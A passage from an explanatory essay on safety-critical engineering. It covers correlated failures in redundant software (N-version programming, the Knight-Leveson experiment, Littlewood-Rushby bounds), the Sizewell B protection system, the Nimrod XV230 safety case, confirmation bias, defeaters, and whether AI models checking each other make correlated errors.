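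The regulators describe the paper as a set of principles, and it is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. The American regulator, the NRC, is working on a follow-up with organisations in France and Germany, according to its website in November 2026. That project is about using language-processing tools in the regulators' own work, such as sorting reports of events at power stations, which is far less hazardous than controlling a reactor. In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 guides. The review found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where clearer guidance could help.

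### No safe state, or nothing to measure

Some systems have no state that is always safe, as the shutdown of Ariane 5's guidance unit and the blocked thrust reversers at Warsaw showed. For these systems, engineers have to show that the fallback is safe in every situation where it might take over. An aircraft's fallback may need to fly and land the aircraft, and the more a fallback has to do, the harder it is to keep simple enough to verify.

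A safe state can also become unsafe if the system stays in it. A radiotherapy machine that stops halfway through a session does no immediate harm, but one that stops every day leaves the tumour untreated. The hospital's safety case might therefore include limits on both the dose and how often the monitor may interrupt treatment.

Other harms cannot be measured in time, or at all, so engineers can limit something related that is easier to count. A bank might let a program make payments of up to £500 without approval, with a daily total of at most £10,000. If separate software enforces both limits, a fault can cost the bank at most £10,000 a day until someone notices it. The limit on single payments alone would not be enough, because the program could make many of them. A developer can similarly restrict which computers and accounts an AI agent can reach.

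These substitutes work well when harm grows with the quantity, as it does with money or radiation, but they are much weaker for information. A company can limit a program to reading 100 customer records an hour, but one record may contain the address of someone in hiding. A limit on the length of a chatbot's answers would not help a nurse who receives the wrong drug dose, because the mistake may be a single digit. The hospital could still check the dose at the pump, using a device that blocks doses above a set limit, but the device would need data on which drug is in the pump and which patient is connected to it.

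## Independent checks and how much they are worth

Two pieces of software usually don't fail independently, so multiplying their failure probabilities gives much too low a figure for the chance that both fail together. Suppose a power station has two protective systems, and each fails to act once in a thousand demands. If they failed independently, both would fail on the same demand with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. A single system would need about three million failure-free test demands to support the same claim, so multiplying would save a lot of testing if the failures were independent.

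An independent check is a second system, method or reviewer that is not expected to make the same errors as the first. Developers who work separately can still make the same error. If two teams who never met each wrote a dose check for the radiotherapy machine's 16-bit processor, both would probably multiply the rate by the time, since that is how physicists write the formula. Both programs would then allow the 6-gray session. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards.

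### Some demands are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often separately written programs should fail together. They imagined all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on it, so θ(x) measures how difficult the demand is.

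A program chosen at random fails on a random demand with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Two programs chosen separately both fail on a particular demand x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand would be the square of their average failure probability. Variance in difficulty between demands adds to this figure, so the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts unless every demand that can occur is equally difficult.

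Suppose that 99 per cent of demands never cause a program to fail, and that each of the remaining 1 per cent causes a program to fail with probability 0.1. One program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent. This is because if one program fails, the demand must be among the difficult 1 per cent, so the other fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

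Some systems run three programs and follow the majority. In the same example, at least two of the three fail with probability 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The system fails about 3.6 times less often than a single program but costs roughly three times as much to write.

Adding more programs would help further here, because most programs handle even the hard demands correctly, but it makes failure more likely on any demand that most programs get wrong. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some demand, a majority vote among three programs fails on it with probability 0.65, and a vote among 101 fails with probability 0.98.

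Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they tried out different assumptions. Their model also takes both programs from the same population of programmers. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later allowed the two to come from different development methods, so that a demand could be hard for one method and easy for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the resulting formula:

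P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods, but it can also be negative. If one method has trouble only with demands that the other handles perfectly, the two never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. This is a good reason to make two systems different on purpose. Nuclear engineers, for example, have one protective channel respond to temperature and another to pressure or flow.

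The covariance for a particular pair is hard to find, because measuring how often two programs fail together takes about as much testing as a single program with the same target. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

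### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Its supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

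Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could consult any reference book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests. On each test, they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

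The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million tests. In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two of those tests.

Some pairs failed together far more often than this average suggests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of the same tests. The Irvine program failed only 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share 0.3 failures.

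About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and several came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The cosine of a small angle hardly changes when the angle does, so with rounded numbers the comparison sometimes gave the wrong result. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification caused any of the shared faults.

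Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. In the critics' own study, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

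Knight and Leveson answered that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so researchers have to count coincident failures. The UCLA study had not reported these. They added that the study's 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. Their best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 test inputs. The NASA team, which included one of Knight and Leveson's critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

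In the UCLA study, testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. The numbers are tiny, but they also fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves behind the mistakes that many people make.

In the experiment, three versions voting together were clearly more reliable than one. According to the reply, a single program failed on 0.07 per cent of tests on average, and a group of three on about 0.004 per cent, some 17 times less often. Daniels and Tudor, who are sceptical of the method, quote Les Hatton's estimate, from the same experiment, of a five- to ninefold improvement. Independent failures would have given an improvement of several hundredfold, so an engineer who multiplied the versions' failure rates would have badly overstated the benefit.

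Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one problem and to programs of at most about a thousand lines. The industrial record is more encouraging. Airbus uses differently designed versions of software in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that its fleets had apparently had no critical failure in the systems that use them. This is reassuring about the aircraft, but it doesn't show how much the second version contributed.

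Regulators have not settled the matter either. Daniels and Tudor reported in 2022 that Europe's aviation regulator would not accept a careful development process as the only protection against an error that disables all of an aircraft's flight controls. The regulator requires independence, but not dissimilar software. Its American counterpart took a different view.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

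Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. The system must have two unlike channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A does a lot, so it is complex and probably contains faults. Channel B does so little that engineers can hope it is perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure.

Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

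P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

With two complex channels, the engineer cannot multiply their probabilities of failure, because a demand that makes one fail is probably hard for the other. But whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a hard demand does not make it more likely that B contains a fault. The bound is cautious, since it holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does.

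If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a one in a hundred chance that B is imperfect, the system fails with probability at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. In the example with hard and easy demands, a system of two complex channels that each failed once in a thousand demands failed with probability 10⁻⁴.

A formal proof of channel B can therefore contribute to the numerical argument in the safety case. The proof reduces pB, the probability that B is imperfect, which directly lowers the bound for the whole system. The chance that the specification is wrong still counts towards pB.

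*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) examines what could go wrong with such a proof, including self-contradictory specifications and mistakes in turning the requirements into logic. Littlewood and Rushby cite it for the view that values of pB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but they admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

Tests of B can still refute the claim. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a test reveals a failure or an analysis finds a fault, the engineers must replace the whole channel rather than repair it, because it was supposed to be perfect and is not. This strict rule gives developers a strong reason to keep channel B small. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failures are so rare that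 it is perfect for practical purposes.

### Causes common to both channels

The product pA × pB leaves out anything that both channels share, such as a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken idea of what the plant needs. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The aircraft landed safely at Amsterdam.

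Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. Rushby counts six layers of redundancy, since each computer was a self-checking pair with a backup. Both computers had faults. The one in charge produced correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and should have warned the crew, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers reported that they had failed. The same misjudgement about what counted as healthy put the wrong computer in charge and blocked the independent warning.

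Littlewood and Rushby allow for such cases by adding a probability C that some common cause defeats both channels. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends assuming. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels until pA and pB were each 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, it is better to spend money on finding shared causes than on improving either channel.

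The engineers' doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose they think it equally likely that their company understood the plant well or badly. If it understood the plant well, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If it understood the plant badly, pA is 0.0019 and pB is 0.019. The average of the two products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. This is nearly twice the bound of 10⁻⁵ they would get by multiplying the average pA, 10⁻³, by the average pB, 10⁻², because pA and pB are both high in the same case.

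Littlewood and Rushby want C to be large enough to cover such links. They also describe Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts, which avoids the problem. If engineers are 95 per cent sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸, leaving aside causes outside both channels. The rule doesn't assume that the doubts are unrelated, but it puts no limit on how high the probability of failure could be within the remaining 15 per cent of doubt.

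*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, describes a more informal approach, in which some assessors choose cautious values for the two failure probabilities, multiply them, and hope that the caution makes up for any dependence. In the example with hard and easy demands, rounding each 10⁻³ up to 10⁻² would give 10⁻⁴, which is the correct value. Rounding up to only 5 × 10⁻³ would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the correct value. Whether the caution is enough depends on the variance, which the assessors don't know.

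A second channel also adds false alarms. If either channel can shut down a reactor, and one causes a needless shutdown every two years while the other causes one every four years, together they cause three every four years. Littlewood and Rushby therefore include these shutdowns in the total risk, weighting each by the harm or expense it causes.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, uses the American reactor design that prompted British engineers to rethink their safety cases in the late 1970s. Littlewood and Rushby's result came from the difficulty of assessing the reactor's protection system in the early 1990s.

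Sizewell B has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary protection system runs on computers, and Westinghouse supplied its software. The secondary system is hardwired, so it does not depend on software.

Each system has four channels and acts when two of them agree, so one broken channel can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. If each channel's hardware failed independently once in a thousand demands, the probability of at least three failing on the same demand would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹. But this calculation applies only to parts that fail independently. If all four channels run the same program and it mishandles some demand, all four fail, as the two identical guidance units on Ariane 5 did.

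Besides shutting down the reactor, the primary system tests its own hardware and manages its spare channels so that it is nearly always available. With these functions, the program came to about 100,000 lines, more than ten times the length of the seL4 kernel. According to Littlewood and Rushby, nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was entirely correct. The requirement was instead a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. This is ten times less demanding than the limit of 10⁻⁴ in British nuclear guidance.

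The inspectors wanted more than test results even for this modest figure. In a 1991 parliamentary answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the government said the inspectors would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. They asked for excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and thorough testing from the prototype to the finished system.

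Besides doing its own extensive reviews, Nuclear Electric had people outside Westinghouse analyse the finished software. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes part of this work. Static analysis means examining a program without running it. The analysts used MALPAS, a set of tools that can compare what code computes with a mathematical statement of what it should compute. "Retrospective" means they did this after the code was written, which is harder than designing the code for analysis from the start.

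Ward also cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, on demonstrating that source code matches the contents of the memory chips. With such a comparison, the safety case no longer has to assume that the compiler worked correctly.

The simple secondary system allowed a weaker claim for the software. Littlewood and Rushby think engineers might have been able to claim that the secondary system's design was free of faults, although a regulator would reasonably accept only high confidence in this, not certainty. If the chance of a design fault in the secondary system were one in a hundred, the chance of both systems failing on a demand would be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵, including an allowance of 10⁻⁵ for common causes. At one demand a year, that is at most about one failure to shut down in 50,000 years.

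These figures are illustrative and leave out hardware failures, which matter for a hardwired system but which engineers understand better than design faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed the full argument only after the station had opened. In this example, making the software ten times more reliable would take ten times as many tests but lower the total only from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

### Production excellence and independent confidence

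The inspectors' requests in 1991 were an early form of a demand that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still makes of computer-based safety systems. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, sets out its two parts, which come from ONR's safety principle ESS.27:

- *Production excellence* means showing that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from the first specification to the system installed in the plant.
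- *Independent confidence-building measures* are assessments of the finished system by separate people, using methods that differ from those the developers used.

Excellent production makes dangerous faults less likely, but the evidence of it comes from the developer and is mostly about the process. An independent assessment examines the product itself, but it is a poor substitute for excellent production because no assessment finds every fault.

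An assessor who combines the two parts, which are arguments about one system, has the same problem with multiplication as one who combines two systems that can each shut down a reactor. Suppose one program in ten leaves production with a dangerous fault, and an independent analysis misses one in ten of the faults that programmers typically make. Multiplying these rates gives one program in a hundred that reaches the plant with a dangerous fault. However, the developers have already removed the faults that are easy to find. If the analysis misses half of the subtle ones that remain, the true figure is one in twenty.

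Some evidence supports this concern. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. ONR's insistence on different methods therefore matters as much as its insistence on different people. A second team that repeats the developers' tests will probably miss the same faults, but a proof attempt or a large set of random tests could expose them.

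The demand also applies to small devices that contain software, such as a sensor that a power station buys from a catalogue. The maker may have designed it for ordinary factories and kept few records, which makes production excellence hard to show. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems*, a guide for its inspectors now in its seventh issue, links such systems to seven conditions of a nuclear site licence. These cover safety documents, periodic reviews, modifications, maintenance and testing, so an operator has to keep the justification up to date for as long as the system is in use.

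Newer stations follow the same pattern. EDF Energy's (2012) safety report for the Hinkley Point C reactor design has a section on production excellence and independent measures, including statistical testing. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, the engineering firm Atkins planned to check the station's protection software with the MALPAS tools, in what would be the largest formal proof yet completed with them.

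It remains unclear how to turn all this evidence into a failure probability. A research report for ONR recommended new guidance on representing software in a power station's risk calculations, including how independent measures could support realistic estimates of the software's reliability. Littlewood and Rushby's bound provides one way to estimate the probability for a simple channel with a proof, but estimates for a program of 100,000 lines still depend mostly on statistical tests and the assessors' judgment.

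### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

N-version programming never became common, partly because five versions of a program cost about five times as much as one. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Developers also increasingly use one AI model to check another's work.

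Eckhardt and Lee's model fits well when one language model writes all the versions. θ(x) is then the probability that a newly generated program fails on demand x. Knight and Leveson needed 27 students to write their programs, but a developer can now generate a thousand, run them on the same tests and estimate θ(x) for each test. The developer can then use the average and variance of θ(x) to work out how much a second version is worth. This works only if the tests include the hard demands and the right answers come from a source other than that model.

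The value of using one AI model to check another depends on how often the checker is wrong when the first model is wrong. Suppose two models each make 500 errors on 10,000 cases. If their errors were independent, they would share about 25, and the checker would catch 95 per cent of the first model's errors. If they share 200, it catches at most 60 per cent. Each model's error rate is 5 per cent in both scenarios, so those rates alone do not show how many errors the checker will catch.

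In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that year that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

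Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to make the same error, and this happens most often to the best models. The results also come from models from 2025 or earlier, tested mostly on exam-style questions rather than programs or specifications. Even so, they are a good reason not to multiply two models' error rates without measuring how often they fail together.

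Similar errors are not surprising, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Two models might both miss, for example, that the hospital's older machine reports its dose rate per minute. A proof checker does not share the models' tendency to make certain errors, but it cannot review the specification.

A hospital that uses a second model to review specifications should test it on mistakes the first model has made. Invented mistakes may be easier to find, which would make the reviewer look better than it is. The radiation detector in the path of the beam is a safer second channel than either model, because it measures the dose without using the specification.

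## Checking the argument itself

The hospital's safety case could have a false conclusion even with a sound proof, honestly reported test results and a working radiation detector. The case might rely on a second person checking every entry, although only one person is on duty on Saturdays. It might cite water-tank measurements that physicists made before an engineer replaced the beam's power supply, so the evidence doesn't cover the machine in its current form. It might leave out the hazard of treating a patient with another patient's settings. The diagram of claims and evidence could still look complete, and an author whose job is to show that the machine is safe may have little reason to look for these mistakes.

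### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, took on fuel from a tanker over Afghanistan. The crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling. Six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

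Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment beside one of the tanks. A hot-air duct ran through this compartment and ignited the fuel. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that both the valve and the duct were working as designed.

Regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, whose predecessors built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the review's finding that the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

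The manual compares several of the case's statements about the compartment with the facts:

| What the case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only when the engines started | Crews used it throughout flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
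| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year by 1988 |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously all year. The mismatch is smaller if the figure was meant to apply to each coupling separately, but the mechanics who repaired the leaks could have pointed out that it was far too optimistic.

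The case also missed the most likely source of the fuel. Earlier flights had shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and that fuel running along the outside could get back in through joints further aft. Nobody had identified this as a hazard to the compartment.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's executive summary, explains how the case won approval. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. At meetings in 2004 it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left this way. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified the duct fire as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader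 later said that it had graded the likelihood of such an explosion as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. This record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because much of it predated two changes. British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s.

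In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. He had recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them itself, make them much shorter, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in the work. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

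Ministers accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as he noted in his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), and set up an independent regulator, which became the Military Aviation Authority. The new name was not widely adopted, and the authority's manual still calls the documents safety cases and defines one as a case that the aircraft "is safe". The authority also found that the documents were too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting it.

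### Arguing for a conclusion

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers going up in twos" and then proposed sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, so he kept answering yes. Proposing 1, 2, 3, which fits the rule but not the guess, would have shown them that the guess was wrong. Six students found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Psychologists call the habit of seeking support for what one already believes *confirmation bias*.

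Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, thinks that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. Someone writing such an argument tends to collect evidence for it, whereas engineers doing hazard analysis look for ways the system could hurt someone. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies, and notes that her list echoes Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case entirely free of the bias.

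The bias could also affect the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of whoever presents the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin replies by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same list, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

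Confirmation bias is a real problem for safety cases, but abolishing them would not remove it. Engineers who work without safety cases may suffer from it too. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in the 737 MAX within a few seconds. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and the process did not correct the assumption.

Critics often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Haddon-Cave said much the same about the military cases he had seen, but he called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. One accident shows how badly a safety case can fail, but not how often this happens or whether inspectors with a list of rules would have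 noticed the valve.

Evidence that safety cases work better than prescriptive rules is thin. The fall in offshore accidents after Piper Alpha coincided with several other reforms. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, from the university where GSN originated, rejected some of the objections to safety cases but found confirmation bias a credible one. They also pointed out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work, so the rules that safety cases replaced have little experimental support either.

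To test directly whether an explicit argument helps reviewers find flaws, researchers could plant flaws in a set of safety cases, give half the reviewers the explicit argument and the other half only the evidence, and count the flaws each group found. Such experiments are rare, perhaps partly because few industries could spare enough experienced assessors. If an explicit argument raised the share of reviewers who notice a particular flaw from 50 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 reviewers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

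### Writing down the doubts

Making authors argue against their own claims can counteract the bias. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from *undercutting* ones, which only give a reason to doubt it.

In the radiotherapy case, the claim is that a patient receives at most 1.2 times the predicted dose, and the evidence is a set of measurements in a water tank. A recorded session in which the detector read 1.3 times the predicted dose would rebut the claim, and the hospital would have to repair the machine or change the limit. Replacing the power supply after the measurements would undercut the claim. The limit might still hold, but the old measurements would no longer support it, and the physicists should repeat them.

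*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a central part of writing a safety case. The case's writers look for defeaters systematically and record each one with the response to it. They can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The safety case is good enough when it is *indefeasible*, meaning that its writers know of no remaining doubt that would change the conclusion. They cannot eliminate doubts that nobody has thought of, but they must search hard enough to make an important one unlikely.

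Bloomfield and Rushby also want nearly every step to be deductive. Suppose an author writes that the machine is safe because engineers have dealt with all the identified hazards. The conclusion does not follow, since there may be hazards that nobody identified. To make the step deductive, the author has to add the premise that the list of hazards is complete. Adding this premise does not make the machine safer, but a reviewer can now ask for evidence of it.

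*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains the method's rule for unresolved doubts. Until somebody refutes a defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt, the claim it affects and every claim above it, up to the claim of safety, count as unsupported.

This rule would have stopped the Nimrod safety case at the handover, when 40 per cent of the hazards were still open. It might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team eventually closed the duct-fire hazard by calling it tolerable, and a careless team can dismiss a defeater just as easily. The rule works only if someone other than the author judges whether the response to a defeater is good enough.

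### Assessors who can refuse

QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, sent someone to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing and asked no intelligent questions there, according to the executive summary. Having a separate company's name on the form gave the ministry's team false reassurance, which was arguably worse than having no adviser.

Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. A former railway inspector described the same weakness to him. The inspector said auditors tended to follow paper trails, checking whether a company complied with its accepted safety case but seldom asking whether the case itself was adequate.

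Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of common traps the Military Aviation Authority reproduces, says part of the problem is that companies train people to put safety cases together but often overlook the different skill of criticising them. A reviewer needs to notice, for example, when the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" rests on a log in which many hazards are still open.

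In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave calls for independence in setting policy, regulating, auditing and enforcing. He also describes a culture at the ministry that rewarded conformity over awkward questions. An assessor inside such an organisation may see a flaw and still approve the safety case. Britain's offshore and nuclear regulators are better placed, because they are outside the companies they regulate and can withhold permission to operate. That power gives companies a strong reason to find flaws before the regulator does.

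Regulators have written guidance to help their assessors check safety cases. ONR gives its nuclear inspectors a guide with one appendix on common problems in safety cases and another on the shortcomings and traps that the Nimrod Review described in safety cases generally. *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, from the CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, begins with a check that a case is suitable for assessment. A case with 40 per cent of its hazards open would probably fail that check if the assessor saw the list of hazards. BAE Systems kept from its customer how many hazards were open, so an assessor also needs access to the original records and, ideally, to the aircraft.

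### What a machine can check

Once each step is deductive, a program can check the argument if it is written in a formal logic. In the radiotherapy case, a predicted dose of at most 2.5 gray and a delivery factor of at most 1.2 imply a maximum dose of 3 gray. If new measurements raise the factor to 1.3, the patient could receive 3.25 gray and the step fails. A checker would catch this failure, which a person updating a case with hundreds of steps might overlook.

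*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies this idea to Assurance 2.0. It describes how to analyse cases with s(CASP), a reasoning engine that can look for problems such as logical inconsistency. Consistency matters because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

A checker is no help with a premise that is consistent with the rest but false. Consider an argument in the spirit of the Nimrod case:

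1. Every compartment where fuel could meet a hot pipe has a fire suppression system.
2. Fuel could meet a hot pipe in this compartment.
3. Therefore this compartment has a fire suppression system.

The reasoning is valid, so any checker would accept it. But the first premise is false, and someone would have to open the compartment to find that out.

A tool might have caught the mistake about when the hot-air duct was in use. If the formal argument had included both the case's statement and the crews' actual practice, in the same terms, a checker would have reported a contradiction. But somebody would first have had to ask the crews how they flew the aircraft, and their answers would probably have revealed the mistake without the tool.

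Formalising a safety case is still worthwhile if the case is large and changes often, because reviewers can then spend their time checking whether its premises are true. It is not worthwhile if the people writing the case spend so long on the logic that nobody goes to look at the machine.

### A number for confidence

Regulators would find it convenient to have a single number for how much confidence a safety case deserves, such as 97 per cent. Many researchers have proposed ways to calculate one from people's confidence in each piece of evidence and each step of the argument.

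The simplest way to calculate confidence in a safety case is to multiply together the confidence in each piece of evidence. If a case rests on 20 pieces of evidence and the assessors are 95 per cent sure of each, the product is 36 per cent. Another team might group the same evidence into five bundles and be 95 per cent sure of each, which gives 77 per cent for the same machine. Multiplying also assumes that the doubts are independent, which is unlikely if the same people produced all the evidence.

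Averaging avoids the low numbers but can hide a serious hazard that nobody has controlled. Suppose a case covers 100 hazards. The assessors are 99 per cent sure that engineers have controlled each of the first 99, but know that they have not controlled the last, which could be a fuel fire. The average confidence is still 98 per cent.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed another approach, *eliminative argumentation*, in which a safety case's authors report how many of the doubts they identified, called defeaters, they have eliminated. A score of eight out of ten means that two doubts remain. However, an author who thinks of only three doubts and answers them all gets a perfect score.

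Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Supporters had usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than testing the methods in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

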